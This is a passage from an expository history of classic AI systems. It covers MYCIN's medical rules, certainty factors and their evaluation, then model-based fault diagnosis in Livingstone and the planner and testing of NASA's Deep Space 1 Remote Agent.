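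Suppose the laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's blood, and the program is trying to identify it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, print part of such a consultation, which uses these two rules (slightly simplified here):

- Rule 003: if the sample came from a sterile source, and the organism matches a member of its family in its use of oxygen and the arrangement of its cells, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.
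- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

Rule 003 could identify the organism, but it requires the family. Rule 037 could supply the family, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule infers that, so the program asks. A third rule identifies round, gram-negative organisms as *Neisseria*, but this organism is a rod, so the rule does not apply.

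Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. The program then displays rule 037, with the three conditions it has already established and the one still open. A second WHY displays the rule one step up the chain, rule 003, which needs the family to find the identity. The doctor can also type HOW with the number of an established condition. For the use of oxygen, the program names the rule behind the conclusion and the strength of the evidence. For the staining test, it reports that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11.

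The program builds these explanations from a record of the rules it has tried, so they show the steps that actually led to the question or conclusion. They do not explain why a rule is true. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, points out that a rule leading directly from A to B may omit several steps of its author's medical reasoning. The team discovered this when it tried to teach with the rules. The rules were enough to solve cases, but students found them hard to understand and remember without the missing steps.

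### The arithmetic of certainty

The specialists described their reasoning with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

Suppose a rule has a strength of 0.7, and the evidence for its condition has a certainty of 0.8. The conclusion then receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If another rule independently supports the same conclusion with 0.4, the program adds 0.4 of what is still missing to reach 1:

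0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736

The order of the two rules makes no difference. When a rule has several conditions, the program multiplies the rule's strength by the certainty of the weakest condition. In one of Shortliffe's examples, the certainties are 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for the use of oxygen, so a rule of strength 0.8 gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the program treats it as unknown and drops the rule. This spares the doctor questions that could hardly affect the result.

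Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. The program originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of eight or nine supporting rules that together reach 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 reduced this to 0.199, just below the cutoff, so one finding could cancel all the others. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which here gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

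Some of the rule strengths came from published statistics, such as those on how the causes of meningitis vary with age. Most were the specialists' own estimates, which combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss it. One rule for patients with burns suggests treating for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics.

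The team argued about these numbers by email in February 1976. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, had given some of them strengths such as 0.05 and 0.1, so that several weak signs together could pass the cutoff. William Clancey objected that the weight of a small sign depends on the other signs present. A doctor might find some combinations of signs nonsensical, but the program would simply add them up. Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford professor's warning that even if the local specialists agreed on the right numbers, specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree.

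### The conflict with probability theory

Shortliffe and Buchanan had tried to give the numbers a basis in probability theory. They defined the certainty factor of supporting evidence as the share of the remaining doubt that it removes:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. In 1976 Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital published an analysis of the assumptions this requires. One difficulty is that a certainty factor measures a change in probability, but a doctor who wants to know the most likely cause needs the resulting probability. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of organism A from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of organism B from 0.1 to 0.37. The certainty factors are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so B ranks first even though A is much more probable. The two measures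 nearly coincide when every hypothesis starts with a very small probability. That is reasonable to assume for a long list of organisms, but MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start with a probability of at least 0.5.

The formula for combining rules also treats every piece of evidence as independent. A high fever and a high white cell count both reflect how severe an infection is, so the second adds less than the formula assumes. Ten rules of strength 0.3 combine to give 0.97, even if all ten rest on the same finding. The result can also depend on how the author words the rules. Suppose that A, B and C are all certainly true. A single rule that concludes D with strength 0.5 if at least one of them holds gives D a strength of 0.5, but three separate rules of the same strength, one for each, give it 0.875.

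*Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the theoretical justification for certainty factors "was flawed". It suggests reading them as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion, rather than how probable the conclusion is.

The flaws affected MYCIN's advice less than one might expect. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule strength to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could rank the organisms in the wrong order and still recommend the right drug, whereas the same error could give a wrong answer in a program that had to name a single organism.

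In 1976, Shortliffe considered a model closer to probability theory, but it would have required specialists to estimate at least two numbers for each rule, and MYCIN was already performing well. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes MYCIN as the forerunner of causal probabilistic networks, which follow probability theory and explicitly represent which facts depend on which.

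### The blinded evaluation

In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice on blood infections. The team had hoped for 90 per cent before any clinical use. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the team was dissatisfied because the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous ones. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight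 specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and without knowing that any came from a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as approval.

| Prescriber | Ratings that approved (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
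|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. This is good evidence that it chose drugs about as well as the Stanford specialists, but weak evidence that it chose better. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on 4 prescriptions in 10. When the team later used the other judges' ratings to score each judge's own recommendations, half of the judges outscored all ten prescribers.

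Five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable organism were for a single case of tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue was that the patient had headaches and other symptoms for a week before coming to hospital. Yu and colleagues point out that once a program has rules for a rare disease, it always checks for it. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. The doctors who treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of them.

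All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose illness its rules did not cover. People had also examined the patients and written the summaries beforehand. The judges rated the prescriptions on paper, so the study did not measure whether patients would recover sooner if their doctors used the program.

### Why it stayed in the laboratory

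The team intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, despite evidence that doctors often chose badly.

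Money and staff were a problem too. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, but the team thought more research was needed, and two of the doctors behind the rules were leaving Stanford. Work on the knowledge base stopped in 1978. Within five years it was badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. The team's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981. It replaced a form the doctors already had to fill in, and using it took them five to seven minutes.

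### The cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised a different concern in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He wrote that if someone tells MYCIN a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

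In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, McCarthy traces the mistake to what the rules leave out. While the antibiotic works, the damaged intestines keep losing fluid, and this loss is the threat to the patient's life. MYCIN's rules link findings to drugs, but they include no predictions of what will happen to the patient and no concept of death. Leaving out the fluid loss is a domain-model error. There is also a goal error, because the goal rule is to choose the best drugs against the organisms rather than to keep the patient alive.

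Some experts told McCarthy that MYCIN was nowhere near usable except in experiments because it "doesn't know its own limitations". If a doctor entered a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program replied that it did not recognise the response. But it checked only whether the word was in its vocabulary. Cholera bacteria were, so the consultation went ahead, although MYCIN's rules dealt with infections of the blood and meningitis. McCarthy also got the program to accept a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, from a male patient. The team had written a rule that men are not pregnant but had not thought to connect it with the source of a sample.

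McCarthy himself answered the cholera example by saying that the doctor would presumably know the diarrhoea needs treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the discussion in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he added that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. This reply is convincing for cholera, since few doctors would overlook severe fluid loss, but less so for subtler omissions. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN particularly for doctors with little experience of specific infections, who are the least likely to notice that something is missing. The WHY command would not help them much, because it can display only rules that someone has written.

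The experts' criticism is therefore right about the program on its own. McCarthy's reply is about a doctor working with the program, and nobody tested whether that combination would have been safe. The 1979 judges were leading specialists who rated the advice without having to act on it.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

Asking the specialists for everything they knew was useless, because they were not used to analyzing their own reasoning. Discussing particular difficult patients worked better. A specialist would explain what had pointed to a diagnosis, the team would turn the explanation into a rule, and further cases would show what the rule had left out. This work became known as knowledge engineering, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to Edward Feigenbaum.

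The team had hoped that the rules would be independent, so that anyone could add one without studying the rest. In practice, a new rule could make the program mishandle cases it had previously handled well, and the team recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change. The knowledge base was also harder to maintain because definitions, causes and chance associations at one hospital were all written in the same format, and the program could not distinguish them. Learning from patient records avoids the interviews but introduces other errors, as a later section shows with a model of pneumonia risk.

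The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing common sense by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984. His team wrote down everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, for example that people who have died stay dead. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc contained more than 24 million rules and other statements and had taken over 1,000 person-years. It found some commercial and government users, but it did not come to know enough to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, though not as a set of statements that people can inspect and correct one by one. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining the two approaches.

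### Rule systems today

MYCIN's team removed its rules about infections and used the rest, including the inference engine, under the name EMYCIN to build advisers on lung function, structural engineering and other subjects. Programs that apply written rules are still common, such as those that warn of dangerous drug combinations or calculate taxes, although people often no longer call them AI.

European law still counts some rule-based programs as AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introductory text counts both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to make such inferences. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as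 an example of the knowledge-based kind. A program like MYCIN would therefore qualify as an AI system, even though it learns nothing from data.

The introductory text also excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules too, so the difference must be in how the program uses them. For each patient, MYCIN combines rules into a line of reasoning that nobody wrote down beforehand, whereas a payroll program follows steps that its programmers laid out in advance. Many programs fall between these two. It is also not entirely clear whether the Act covers classical planners. The guidelines list search and optimisation methods among the knowledge-based approaches, but they exclude systems based on "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. The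 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

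## Livingstone: finding a spacecraft fault from a physical model

MYCIN's rules linked findings to drugs without describing what an infection does to the body. Engineers often know how each part of a machine should behave and how the parts connect, and model-based diagnosis uses this knowledge. The program predicts the sensor readings, compares its predictions with the actual readings, and looks for combinations of working and broken parts that are consistent with the actual readings. It doesn't need records of past faults or rules linking symptoms to causes. Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak developed Livingstone at NASA's Ames Research Center to apply this method to spacecraft, and it flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999.

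### A circuit with a wrong sum

Livingstone grew out of earlier work on electronic circuits. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) explain their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, using a circuit in which three multipliers (M1 to M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2). The inputs are a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, d = 3 and e = 3.

| Part | What it computes | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
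| M1 | a × c | 6 | – |
| M2 | b × d | 6 | – |
| M3 | c × e | 6 | – |
| A1 | M1 + M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | M2 + M3 | 12 | 12 |

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would put out 12. It puts out 10, so at least one of these three parts is broken. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict.

A2's output is the expected 12, but it leads to a second conflict. If M1 and A1 work, M1 supplies 6, and M2 must supply 4 because A1 puts out 10. If M3 and A2 also work, A2 adds the 4 from M2 to the 6 from M3 and puts out 10. Its measured output is 12, so at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is broken.

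A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. M1 and A1 belong to both conflicts, so either of them is enough on its own. M2 belongs only to the first and needs a partner from the second. This gives four minimal diagnoses, which no longer explain the readings if you take a part away:

- M1 alone, which puts out 4 instead of 6.
- A1 alone, which adds 6 and 6 and gets 10.
- M2 with M3. M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8, so A2 still gets 12.
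- M2 with A2. M2 puts out 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12.

The program allows a broken part to output anything, so nobody has to list the ways a multiplier can fail. For the same reason, adding more broken parts to a diagnosis never makes it contradict the readings. Of the 32 combinations of working and broken parts, 27 are still possible, and the program represents them all by the four minimal ones.

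### Where to measure next

To choose between the diagnoses, the program needs the parts' failure rates. In de Kleer and Williams's example, each part has a 1 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others. After the two measurements, M1 alone and A1 alone each have a 0.478 probability of being the fault, and each pair has a probability of less than 0.005.

A technician can now measure the output of one of the multipliers. M1 should put out 4 if it is the only broken part, and 6 if A1 is. M2 and M3 should put out 6 in both cases, so measuring them would reveal little. The program makes this comparison by calculating the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

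H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability of diagnosis i. H is large when many diagnoses are about equally likely, and zero when one is certain. For each possible measurement, the program works out how likely each result is and how large H would be after it. It recommends the measurement that gives the lowest H on average, which in this example is M1's output.

If M1 puts out 6, it cannot be the only broken part, and the probability that A1 alone is broken rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping once a diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. But in their example the broken parts are really M2 and A2, whose faults cancel out in the second sum, so a technician who stopped at 0.942 would replace a healthy adder. Two more measurements show that M2 puts out 4, so it must be broken, and that M3 puts out 6, so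 A2 must be broken too. The probability of 0.942 was correct given the readings and the failure rates, but a diagnosis with that probability is still wrong in about 6 cases in 100, as it was here.

The model also greatly reduces the number of probabilities that people must estimate. To apply probability theory, a doctor needs to know how likely each finding is under each disease. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that 10 hypotheses and 5 yes-or-no tests require 2,420 such numbers. MYCIN's team had avoided a much smaller estimating task of this kind. The circuit program calculates these probabilities from the model and needs only one failure rate for each part.

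This method assumes that measuring does not disturb the circuit, that parts fail independently, and that a value stays the same once measured. The last assumption excludes loose contacts and other faults that come and go.

### Valves that can stick

Unlike a circuit with fixed inputs, a rocket engine changes state whenever a valve opens, so Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe each part by a set of modes. For a valve, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, list open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. Each mode specifies how the part behaves. For instance, nothing flows into or out of a closed valve. Commands switch a part between its normal modes, and failures, each with a stated probability, can put it into a broken one. The model also includes the connections between parts. A valve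 gets its commands from an electronic driver, so it can open on command only if the driver is on.

After each command, Livingstone works out which modes the parts should be in and what the sensor readings should be. If the actual readings differ, it tries combinations of failures, starting with the most likely, until it finds some that are consistent with the readings. When a combination leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the conflict that caused it and skips other combinations that contain the same conflict.

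Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft modelled on Cassini, the Saturn probe. The model had 80 parts with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10^43 combinations. Because Livingstone skips most combinations, it checked only 4 to 16 in each of seven failure scenarios and needed at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. It usually found two explanations rather than one because the spacecraft had few sensors.

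*The Livingstone Model of a Main Propulsion System*, by Bajwa and Sweet (2002), shows how the program diagnoses a stuck valve. Their model covered the propellant system of the X-34, a reusable rocket plane that NASA cancelled before it flew. In one simulation, the valve that lets pressurised helium into the fuel tank stuck closed. Livingstone returned four diagnoses, each ranked by the negative logarithm of its probability, rounded to a whole number. Each increase of one in rank means a diagnosis is about ten times less likely.

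| Diagnosis | Rank |
|---|---|
| Valve stuck closed | 2 |
| Valve stuck closed, and its position switch faulty | 5 |
| Position switch and tank pressure sensor both faulty | 5 |
| Unknown fault in the valve | 5 |

If the valve were healthy, the switch (rank 3) and the pressure sensor (rank 2) would both have to be wrong. The probabilities of independent failures multiply, so their ranks add up to 5. The correct diagnosis is about a thousand times more likely.

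Livingstone uses the same model to choose a repair. Bajwa and Sweet explain that the model relates the commands, the state of the system and the sensor readings. The program can predict the readings from the commands and the state, or infer the state from the commands and the readings. To choose a repair, it can look for commands that lead from the current state to a desired one.

In Williams and Nayak's main example, a spacecraft has two engines, and the left one overheats and stops producing thrust. Several combinations of valves would supply the right engine instead. Some of these are pyro valves, which can change position only once and need much more power than ordinary ones. Livingstone searches for the set of commands that restores thrust using the fewest resources, which here means firing two pyro valves and opening the remaining ordinary valves on that side. A fuel valve stuck closed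 on the left could require the same repair. If the valve had stayed shut only because its driver had hung, resetting the driver would use far fewer resources. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead directly to an irreversible action, such as firing the pyro valves when the engine works and only the thrust sensor is broken.

### Rising, falling, steady

Livingstone's model of a valve describes whether anything flows, not how many litres flow per second. For pressure and thrust, it is enough to know whether the value is normal. Provan (1999) similarly describes the pressures in a rocket engine as high, nominal, low or very low.

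These descriptions come from qualitative physics, which tries to predict how things behave without exact numbers. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, Kenneth Forbus, and Benjamin Kuipers developed three influential versions of it in the 1980s. In *A view on qualitative physics*, de Kleer (1993) counts his paper with Brown among the first in a field that had since grown large.

De Kleer and Brown replaced ordinary equations with ones that contain only directions of change. The flow through a valve increases if the pressure across it rises or the opening widens. If P stands for the pressure, A for the size of the opening and Q for the flow, this becomes

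∂Q = ∂P + ∂A

where each term is + (rising), 0 (steady) or − (falling). Adding these signs works as follows:

| | ∂A = + | ∂A = 0 | ∂A = − |
|---|---|---|---|
| **∂P = +** | + | + | undecided |
| **∂P = 0** | + | 0 | − |
| **∂P = −** | undecided | − | − |

If the pressure rises while the opening narrows, the two changes affect the flow in opposite directions. The flow may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which effect is stronger, and the signs alone do not determine that. A program has to consider all three possibilities, and they multiply if other quantities depend on the flow.

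Qualitative reasoning can still predict a good deal. Forbus described processes such as heating and boiling, and the conditions under which each starts and stops. If you put a pan of water on a hot stove, the temperature rises to the boiling point and stays there while the water level falls, until the pan is dry. A program can derive this sequence without the size of the pan. Kuipers's program, QSIM, generates every course events could take. For a bath with the tap running and the plug out, the water may settle at some level or overflow, and QSIM cannot determine which. If the model is right, QSIM's list always includes what will happen, but it may also include physically impossible courses.

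Muscettola and colleagues report that qualitative models were practical for Livingstone, although Elisha Sacks and Jon Doyle had argued in 1992 that qualitative equations were "far too general for practical use". The simple descriptions were quick to write while the engineers were still designing the hardware, and they stayed valid when the design changed. If the engineers chose a valve that gave more thrust, "normal thrust" meant a different number, but the model stayed the same.

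Both sides have a point, because diagnosis can work with a less precise model than prediction can. A program can detect missing thrust without calculating exactly how much there should be. But if the model predicts only that the pressure might be rising, steady or falling, no reading can contradict it, and a fault can go unnoticed. The X-34 team had this problem with its tanks, where incoming helium raises the pressure and venting lowers it. They solved it by having separate software compare the rate of pressure change with numerical thresholds and pass the result to Livingstone as a label. The team had to adjust the thresholds and the model together over several rounds of testing, so the separate software required some of the work that the qualitative model had saved.

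### When the model is wrong

De Kleer and Williams state that troubleshooting presumes a correct model, so the program attributes every mismatch to a faulty part. Suppose that every part in their circuit works, but the model is wired incorrectly, and M1 actually multiplies b and c instead of a and c. M1 then correctly puts out 2 × 2 = 4, A1 puts out 10, and A2 puts out 12, which are the readings in the example. The program identifies M1 and A1 as possible faults and recommends measuring M1's output. The measurement of 4 appears to prove that M1 is broken, but when the technician replaces it, the new multiplier also puts out 4.

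Livingstone can also identify the wrong part as faulty when the real fault is missing from its model. The X-34 model did not include leaking tanks. A leak lowers the pressure, so Livingstone would probably have diagnosed a vent valve stuck open or a faulty pressure sensor. Each part can have an "unknown" mode that is consistent with any behaviour, but its low probability puts it near the bottom of the list of possible diagnoses.

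Faulty sensors are hard to tell from faulty machinery when there are few sensors to compare. Livingstone treats sensors as parts that can break, which is a clear improvement on trusting them. But when the X-34 team simulated a vent valve stuck open, Livingstone ranked the correct diagnosis and a faulty pressure sensor as equally likely, both at rank 2. In another simulation, two pressure regulators both let through too much pressure, and Livingstone ranked a faulty sensor as likelier (rank 2) than the real cause (rank 4). An operator who trusted the top diagnosis would have ignored a true warning of high pressure. However, Bajwa and Sweet report that the likeliest diagnosis was right in almost all of their scenarios.

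The number of possible fault combinations remains a problem in principle. De Kleer and Williams found that the work usually grew with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, but even the number of minimal diagnoses can grow exponentially in the worst case. Livingstone limits the work by stopping after the few most likely explanations, so it may miss a true but improbable one. The first version also kept only one hypothesis at a time. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2007), its successor, Livingstone 2, keeps several and can revise an earlier diagnosis when new readings arrive.

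### 143 days in orbit

NASA tried Livingstone 2 on a working satellite, Earth Observing One, in 2004 and 2005. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that the program correctly handled 16 of 17 planned test scenarios, most of them with simulated faults. The team did not count the remaining scenario as validated. Livingstone 2 then monitored the satellite's cameras and data recorder for at least 143 days. None of the parts it covered failed in that time, so this monitoring is evidence about false alarms but not about how well the program finds real faults.

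Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms. In the first, the satellite began collecting data before it had finished a transmission to the ground. Livingstone 2 detected that the data recorder had changed state but had not received the commands that caused the change. In the second, an overloaded processor delayed the message that a camera mechanism had received the command to switch on. The power came on before the message reached Livingstone 2, so it diagnosed a failure. In both cases its reasoning was correct for the information it had, and the error was in the software that supplied the information.

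The satellite's ordinary fault protection consisted mostly of rules that each checked a single reading. For example, if the battery charge fell below 85 per cent, the software sent a message, and between 30 and 70 per cent it put the satellite into a power-saving state. Such rules do not identify causes. If a shared power supply fails, many of them trip at once and fill the operators' screen with warnings. When Hayden and colleagues simulated a power failure in the mechanism that moves a camera cover, Livingstone 2 diagnosed a fault in the power supply, not in the cover that had failed to move. But anyone can read the rules, and controllers can switch off a single one. They did so when the satellite had to turn towards the Sun with its covers open, which is safe while it is in the Earth's shadow.

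Hayden and colleagues also report that Livingstone 2 could not represent a relief valve that opens by itself under pressure, a part that wears out gradually, or a fault that causes another, such as a failed regulator whose pressure surge destroys a valve downstream. It could not indicate how serious a fault was or how soon someone had to act. The team left the satellite's power system, attitude control and a camera cooler out of the model because these vary continuously. Simple qualitative models worked well for valves, switches and covers, but less well for systems in which amounts matter.

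In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010), engineers who worked on the method, write that its benefits in the field had not matched their expectations.

### Detectors trained on telemetry

The main alternative today is to train a statistical learner on telemetry, the readings a spacecraft sends home. A common design learns from normal operation to predict the next readings and raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much. Given the stuck helium valve, it would detect that the tank pressure had departed from its usual curve. It could detect a leaking tank in the same way, even though nobody had thought of leaks. It can also cover coolers and batteries, whose gradual changes Hayden and colleagues had to leave out. Such a learner therefore has an advantage over a model that lists the possible faults when the task is to detect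 that something is wrong.

Finding the cause is harder for such a detector. A faulty valve, a faulty sensor or a leak can each produce an unusual pressure curve, and a record of normal operation contains no examples of these faults. A detector could learn to tell them apart if it were trained on labelled examples of each, but such examples are scarce. The 143 days on Earth Observing One would have supplied none for the parts that Livingstone 2 covered. Kurtoglu, Mengshoel and Poll (2008) named the lack of data sets as one of the main obstacles to developing diagnostic software for aerospace vehicles.

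More data has since become available. In 2024 the European Space Agency released telemetry from three missions in which engineers had marked the anomalies. In the accompanying tests, common detection algorithms did not meet operators' needs, though newer detectors may have closed some of the gap. Labelled telemetry from OPS-SAT, a small experimental satellite, followed in 2025. Its labels mark each fragment as normal or anomalous, so a detector trained on them learns when to raise an alarm but not which part failed or which valve to open instead.

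Model-based and learned fault detectors can both raise false alarms when a spacecraft does something new. Partway through the Earth Observing One experiment, Livingstone 2 had to cover an outgassing procedure during which a camera cover stays partly open. The model had no partly open mode for normal operation, so the team added one. A detector trained on earlier telemetry could make a generalisation error in this case, and its operators would have to collect readings from the procedure and retrain it, or silence the alarm in the meantime.

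## Deep Space 1: what went wrong when a planner flew a spacecraft

Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1 as part of a larger experiment, in which NASA gave a program called the Remote Agent control of the probe for about 35 hours in May 1999. Spacecraft normally carry out long lists of timed commands that engineers have written and checked on the ground. The Remote Agent instead received goals and worked out the commands on board. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues report in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* that NASA had never before run an AI planner on a spacecraft's flight processor.

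The Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned the goals into a plan. The executive broke each activity in the plan into commands, sent them and checked the results. Livingstone worked out which components were working and suggested repairs.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the system handled faults such as a camera that did not switch on. The executive asked Livingstone for a repair, such as sending the command again, and the plan continued if the repair worked in time. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the fault. The planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce one on the spacecraft's 20 MHz processor. The spacecraft could wait in standby indefinitely, so a failure to find a plan would normally delay the mission without endangering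 the spacecraft. During a comet flyby, however, the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready.

### Planning with minimum and maximum gaps

Unlike a classical planner, the planner on Deep Space 1 had to allow for activities that took time and overlapped, since the engine could thrust for hours while other systems were active. It arranged activities on parallel timelines, such as one for the direction the spacecraft pointed, one for the camera and one for the engine. The domain model contained rules for how activities on different timelines had to fit together. The engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the spacecraft had to point in a constant direction during thrusting, and thrusting needed 2,416 watts.

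The planner could leave exact times open by treating the start and end of each activity as variables, linked by minimum and maximum gaps. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) had analysed this kind of problem. Suppose the spacecraft has to turn towards an asteroid (20 minutes), take pictures (40 minutes) and turn back to Earth (20 minutes). The pictures must start 5 to 15 minutes after the first turn ends, to let vibrations die down. The second turn must start no more than 30 minutes after the pictures end, and everything must be finished by minute 120.

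The shortest possible schedule takes 20 + 5 + 40 + 20 = 85 minutes, so the first turn can start as late as minute 35. The other ranges follow in the same way:

| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to asteroid | 0 | 35 |
| Take pictures | 25 | 60 |
| Turn back to Earth | 65 | 100 |

The executive picks the actual times as it goes and updates the remaining ranges. If the first turn starts at minute 10, the pictures must start between minutes 35 and 45. If that turn takes 10 minutes longer than expected, the range moves to between 45 and 55, and the spacecraft can still meet the deadline. If the deadline were 90 minutes instead of 120, the plan would have only 5 minutes of slack, and the same delay would make it impossible.

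A program can quickly check whether a given set of gaps is consistent. Choosing which activities to include, and in what order, is harder. When a choice led to a contradiction, the Deep Space 1 planner undid its most recent choice and tried another. This works well if the mistake is recent, but after an early mistake the planner may try a huge number of variations on the later choices before it gets back to the cause, a problem programmers call thrashing. Muscettola and colleagues describe a plan with 156 activities and states for which the search took 649 steps, about a third of them dead ends.

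### Eight hundred bugs

Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) write in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that a planner can fail by finding no plan in the time allowed or by returning an incorrect one. Comparing plans only with the domain model would have missed errors in the model itself, so they also used a separate list of requirements. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the list in plain English, and a validator tested every plan against a logical version of it.

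Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team tested the planner on about 200 variations of its starting state and goals, and Livingstone in hundreds of likely fault situations. The team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. (Bernard and colleagues count only 580 problem reports over two years, perhaps because developers fixed many bugs without filing a report.) Most of these tests ran on simulators that could skip idle time. The most realistic testbeds, which included spare flight hardware, ran no faster than the spacecraft, and other teams needed them too. The team managed only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them.

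The planner's inputs had 20 parameters, such as the start time, the length of a turn and the number of asteroids to photograph, with billions of possible combinations. Smith and colleagues chose a few values for each parameter. One set of 119 tests changed a single value at a time from a case known to work. Another set of 126 tests covered every pair of the chosen values.

| Kind of bug | Found by changing one value | Found only by testing pairs | Found in other ways |
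|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |

Before it flew, the planner had at least 51 bugs that led to incorrect plans. Testing pairs of values was most useful for finding cases where the planner failed to produce a plan in time. Smith and colleagues suspect that these failures often come from several constraints acting together, which changing one value at a time is less likely to reveal.

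### When the slack disappeared

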